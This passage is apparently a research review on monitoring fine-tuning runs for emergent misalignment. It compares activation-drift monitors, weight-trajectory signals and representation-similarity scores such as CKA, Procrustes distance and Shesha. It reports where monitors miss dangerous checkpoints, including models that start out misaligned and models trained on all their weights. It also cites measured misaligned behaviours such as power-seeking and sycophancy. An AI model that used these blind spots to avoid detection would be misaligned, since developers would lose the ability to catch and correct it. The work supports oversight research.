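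The test datasets also resembled the calibration data. All the dangerous checkpoints came from the two sets of bad advice, and the calibration data already included bad medical advice. When Nghiem and colleagues removed every advice dataset from calibration, the monitor missed 7.6% of the dangerous checkpoints. The calibration data still included stories that praise reckless sports, which had made all four models misaligned. When they removed those stories too, the monitor missed 68.0%, including every dangerous checkpoint for three of the four models. The monitor therefore seems to need examples of training that made the same model misaligned, though the examples can be about a different subject.

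### When the alarm came

The misalignment rate passed 6% in 24 of the 36 test runs. The monitor's first alarm came before that point in 4 of those runs, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in 4. The median lead was zero and the mean was 0.4 training steps. By this report's definitions, the monitor gave early warning in one out of six dangerous runs.

We can work out the timing of each alarm from the published averages and error counts. Three alarms came ten steps early, one came twenty steps early, and four came ten steps late. All three Llama runs on financial advice had an early alarm, and all three Gemma runs on subtly wrong advice had a late one. This suggests that the monitor's estimates ran slightly high for the first combination of model and data and slightly low for the second. If internal drift generally came before misaligned answers, we would expect the early alarms to be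 spread more widely.

However, this was not a good test of whether activations contain an earlier signal. Nghiem and colleagues trained the monitor to predict the misalignment rate at the current checkpoint, so a perfect monitor would have a lead of zero. Training it to predict the rate two or three checkpoints later would show whether a longer lead is possible. Checkpoints were also ten steps apart, so the 16 alarms recorded at the onset could have preceded it by a few steps.

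The onset is uncertain because the behavioural test uses only 72 answers. The measured rate exceeds 6% only if at least five are misaligned. If a model's true rate were 9%, there would be about a 21% chance of four or fewer misaligned answers. If it were 4%, there would be about a 16% chance of five or more. Sampling error in the test could therefore produce an apparent lead or delay of one checkpoint.

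A developer could get earlier alarms by lowering the threshold from 6% to, say, 3%, but this would also flag runs that level off below the limit. One Llama run on insecure code, for example, ended with 4.0% of its answers misaligned.

Nghiem and colleagues present the monitor mainly as a low-compute way to decide when to run a full behavioural test. For each checkpoint, it processes 115 prompts without generating or grading any answers. All five of its false flags came in runs that later became dangerous, and it raised none in the 12 runs that stayed safe.

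A short delay also does less harm in training than it does with a robot, because a developer can go back to a saved checkpoint. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested this approach using only the models' behaviour. It checked models every five steps as they learned to write insecure code, and found that on average 93% of the task learning came before emergent misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, a developer could have kept a checkpoint with at least 90% of the task performance and no emergent misalignment. Frequent behavioural tests can therefore prevent much of the harm without advance warning, although they take more compute than reading activations.

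### Drift without harm

To see how much drift comes from fine-tuning in general, Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned each model separately on two versions of the sports stories. Both versions used the same prompts, but for the second, GPT-4o wrote a safety-conscious story to replace each reckless one.

Training on the reckless stories led to misalignment rates between 7.4% and 26.4%, depending on the model, while training on the safe ones led to at most 0.5%. Yet the safe stories still moved the activations, with total drift along the seven traits reaching 72% of the dangerous level in Llama, 65% in Qwen and about a third in the other two models. This harmless training could easily trigger an alarm based on the size of the drift.

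The full monitor performed much better because it also uses the direction of the drift. Overall, it flagged 0.9% of the safe checkpoints and missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones, but it missed four of Qwen's eight dangerous checkpoints, all of them close to the 6% limit.

Longer training makes the size of the drift even less useful. When Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned the models for 626 steps on Alpaca, a harmless set of instructions and answers, none became misaligned, but an alarm based only on drift along the main axis flagged about 69% of the checkpoints. They largely fixed this by adding the step number and the drift per step to the alarm's inputs, and a long harmless run to its calibration data. The new alarm flagged at most 2.8% of the Alpaca checkpoints for any model and caught every dangerous checkpoint in equally long runs on financial advice.

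### When the calibration stops working

Most of the runs used LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The next table shows how the monitor performed when the training or the model changed.

| Change after calibration | Dangerous checkpoints missed |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8% |
| Reworded system prompts for the traits | 8.8% |
| Training all the weights instead of using LoRA | 21.7% |
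| A new model, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 0% |
| A new model, Qwen 2.5 (14 billion parameters) | 100% |
| The same Qwen model, after recalibration | 16.4% |
| A model that was already misaligned | 100% |

With full training, the monitor still ranked dangerous checkpoints above safe ones fairly well (AUROC 0.93), but its predicted rates were too low for the old threshold. Drift also levelled off within ten steps, compared with about 60 for LoRA, which leaves almost no time for it to serve as a warning at the same checkpoint spacing.

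The failure on already misaligned models is harder to fix. The monitor measures drift from the model's starting point, so a model that begins misaligned starts with zero drift. Recalibration did not restore a reliable balance between misses and false flags. An operator who fine-tunes a model from an unknown source would therefore have to test its behaviour first, because a lack of flags would be little evidence that the starting model was safe.

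### Sharp turns in the weights

Misalignment might also show up as a sudden turn in the path of the weights during training. Turner and colleagues (2025) reported such a turn in LoRA weights as a model becomes misaligned. In *An Emergent Mirage* (July 2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues tried to reproduce this by training Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again.

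For the adapter weights $v_t$ at step $t$, they calculated

$$\cos\left(v_{t-5} - v_t,\; v_{t+5} - v_t\right).$$

This is −1 if the weights keep moving in a straight line, 0 if they turn at a right angle and +1 if they reverse. (The sign is the opposite of the one used for the curvature of conversations.)

There was a spike near step 200 of the first phase, but no matching change in the rate of misaligned answers. The later phases had many smaller peaks and troughs, whether the model was becoming more aligned or less. An alarm based on such spikes would not have consistently matched the model's behaviour.

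Rao and colleagues compare the spike from a run with a single small adapter to misalignment rates from a run that adapted many more parts of the model. This weakens the comparison, although they report that the fluctuating pattern appeared in both setups.

The study also measures weights, not activations, so it doesn't directly contradict the trait-space results. A LoRA adapter affects the model only through the product of two matrices, $BA$, so its weights can change without changing what the model computes. For example, doubling every entry of $A$ and halving every entry of $B$ leaves $BA$ the same, and therefore the model's activations too.

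Rao and colleagues also show how the choice of training data can distort the timing of a behavioural change. In their original data, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. About 40 safe examples seemed enough to undo the misalignment, and further risky training did not bring it back. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and risky training could misalign the model again. A study that used the original data to measure how long before the behavioural change an internal signal appeared could have been timing a response to answer length.

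### Drift during ordinary fine-tuning

Most developers don't fine-tune on harmful advice. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (Elcock, Shen and colleagues, July 2026) trained four models on mathematics and programming, then measured changes in behaviours such as refusal, sycophancy and power-seeking. It compared imitation of worked examples with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check.

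For each of seven concepts, they collected pairs of inputs with opposite behaviour and measured how far apart their average activations lay:

$$\frac{\|\mu_{\text{pos}} - \mu_{\text{neg}}\|_{\text{after}}}{\|\mu_{\text{pos}} - \mu_{\text{neg}}\|_{\text{before}}}.$$

A ratio of 0.87, for example, means that fine-tuning brought the two groups 13% closer together.

Across trained checkpoints, changes in this distance correlated with changes in behaviour for all seven concepts, with strengths ranging from 0.57 for coordination with other AI systems to 0.95 for power-seeking. This is good evidence that internal and behavioural drift occur together, but it does not show which comes first. Elcock and colleagues compared the two at the same checkpoints and did not test whether a change in distance predicts a later change in behaviour.

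A developer would also have trouble using the distances as a warning. The correlation was positive for five concepts and negative for sycophancy and power-seeking, so the same internal change can accompany better behaviour on one measure and worse behaviour on another. Behavioural drift was not always harmful, either. Training on worked examples improved behaviour in 28 of the 60 combinations of model and behavioural measure, worsened it in 30 and left it unchanged in two.

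Some behaviours, including sycophancy in one published example, got worse early in training and then partly recovered, while the model's representations kept moving further from the original ones. A warning based on that distance would have grown stronger as the behaviour improved.

Elcock and colleagues found that alignment had often changed substantially by the time a model had learned its task, which makes early stopping look less promising than it does in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. The results may differ because one study trained models on insecure code and the other on ordinary mathematics and programming.

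*Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the timing of internal and behavioural change. Persistent homology describes the shape of a cloud of points by joining every pair within some distance $\varepsilon$ of each other, then recording which loops appear and disappear as $\varepsilon$ grows. For example, four points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1 form a loop when $\varepsilon$ reaches 1. The loop disappears when $\varepsilon$ reaches about 1.41, the length of the diagonals, because joining opposite corners fills it in.

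Researchers fine-tuned four language models on examples of helpful and harmless answers. At each checkpoint, they measured how fast the loops in the activations and the model's next-token probabilities were changing. The loops were always changing fastest no later than the probabilities were, and in several cases slightly earlier.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing that activations change first, but a developer couldn't use the peak directly as an alarm. A peak is recognisable only after the rate of change has started to fall. The peak also occurred early in successful training, so it isn't a sign of failure. In the three models that had not been instruction-tuned, the activations reorganised while the models kept refusing about 2% to 3% of harmful requests. An alarm meant to predict a change in refusals would have been false in all three.

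### CKA, Procrustes distance and Shesha

A more general approach compares the representations of the same inputs before and after a change, without choosing traits or concepts. The original representations form a table $X$ and the new ones form a table $Y$, with one row per input and each column centred on zero.

**CKA**, which Lehmann and colleagues used on satellite and aerial pictures, compares the two arrangements of points:

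$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It stays at 1 even if the whole cloud rotates.

**Procrustes distance** rotates one cloud to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what is left over:

$$\min_R \|XR - Y\|_F,$$

where $R$ can be any rotation or reflection. If both tables are first scaled to the same total size, the result can be turned into a similarity between 0 and 1.

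Suppose a representation has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 9 and 1. Fine-tuning leaves the first unchanged and replaces the second with unrelated noise of the same variance. CKA is then $9^2/(9^2 + 1^2) = 0.988$, a drift of 1.2%. Procrustes similarity is $9/(9+1) = 0.9$, a drift of 10%. CKA squares the variances, so a change in the smaller coordinate barely affects it. CKA may therefore miss damage if the model relies on that coordinate, while Procrustes distance may cause a false alarm if it doesn't.

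**Shesha** comes from Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*. It looks at one set of representations at a time:

1. Split the coordinates at random into two halves.
2. Using each half alone, calculate the cosine distance between every pair of inputs.
3. Compute the rank correlation between the two lists of distances, and average the result over 30 random splits.

A score near 1 means that the similarities between inputs are roughly the same whichever half of the coordinates is used. Unlike CKA, the score can change when the cloud rotates, because rotation changes how the information is spread over the coordinates. In one demonstration, a rotation reduced Shesha from 0.903 to nearly zero while CKA stayed at exactly 1.

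A useful model can have a low stability score. DINOv2's features transfer well to new tasks, yet it ranked in the bottom quarter of 170 vision models for stability on five of six datasets.

### The Geometric Canary

*The Geometric Canary* (Raju, April 2026) proposes Shesha as an early warning of failure in deployed language models. Unlike the split-half version, the drift score in these tests uses all the coordinates to calculate the distances between inputs, once before the change and once after. The score is 1 minus the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. If the distances between three inputs go from 1, 2 and 3 to 1.5, 2.2 and 2.9, the drift is zero because their order is the same.

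Raju attributes Shesha's advantage over CKA partly to Shesha's sensitivity to rotation. But *Geometric Stability* itself points out that cosine distances that use all the coordinates don't change when the cloud of points rotates. That explanation therefore can't apply to this version of the score.

In the main test, Raju added random noise at 51 levels, from 0 to 0.5, to 26 models that turn sentences into vectors. At each level, Raju measured drift in three ways, along with the accuracy of a simple classifier that used the vectors. All three drift measures increased almost consistently as accuracy fell, with rank correlations of 0.927 for Shesha, 0.935 for Procrustes distance and 0.937 for CKA. Since more noise both moves the vectors and lowers accuracy, we would expect high correlations from any reasonable measure of drift.

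Raju then set an alarm at 5% drift for each measure. On average, Shesha crossed it at a noise level of 0.123 and CKA at 0.136. Shesha crossed first in 19 of the 26 models, and the two tied in the other seven. "First" here means at a lower noise level, since no time passes in the experiment. Raju doesn't compare any of the alarms with the point at which accuracy first fell.

The published averages give a rough idea of how that comparison would turn out.

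| Noise level | Loss of accuracy | Shesha drift | CKA drift | Procrustes drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 6.1% |
| 0.06 | 0.2% | 1.9% | 1.4% | 9.2% |
| 0.10 | 0.4% | 5.4% | 3.9% | 15.4% |
| 0.15 | 1.4% | 11.5% | 9.0% | 23.2% |
| 0.25 | 5.0% | 32.9% | 27.1% | 39.4% |

Average accuracy had already begun to slip by the time Shesha reached its threshold, though a loss of 0.4% could be partly chance. An operator who could tolerate a 5% loss would have had a warning from all three measures, while one who could tolerate almost none would have had a warning only from Procrustes distance, which crossed its threshold at 0.040 on average. (The text and the caption to these figures name different datasets for the accuracy test, so the match is approximate.)

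Shesha's lead over CKA also comes mostly from its larger drift values, which are about 1.3 times CKA's in this range. Lowering CKA's threshold from 5% to 4% would remove most of the difference. Bruin's comparison of drift scores on fashion reviews had the same problem. In a separate test that used artificial LoRA changes and did not depend on one threshold, the AUROCs were 0.990 for Shesha, 0.988 for Procrustes distance and 0.987 for CKA.

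The case against Procrustes distance is that it raises too many false alarms. It raised an alarm 44% of the time when the LoRA changes lowered accuracy by less than 1%, compared with 7.3% for both Shesha and CKA. (A chart in the same paper gives 38.7% for Procrustes distance and 6.5% for Shesha.) But this definition counts every alarm before a 1% loss as false, even if a larger loss follows. Separating useful early alarms from needless ones would require tracking each model as the damage grows to see whether its accuracy later falls.

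Raju also compared 23 pairs of related language models, nearly all of them a base model and its instruction-tuned version. The drift measured by Shesha averaged 25.1%, about twice the 12.9% measured by CKA, and was above 10% in every pair. The 5% alarm would therefore have gone off for all 23, although developers had made most of these changes deliberately to improve the models.
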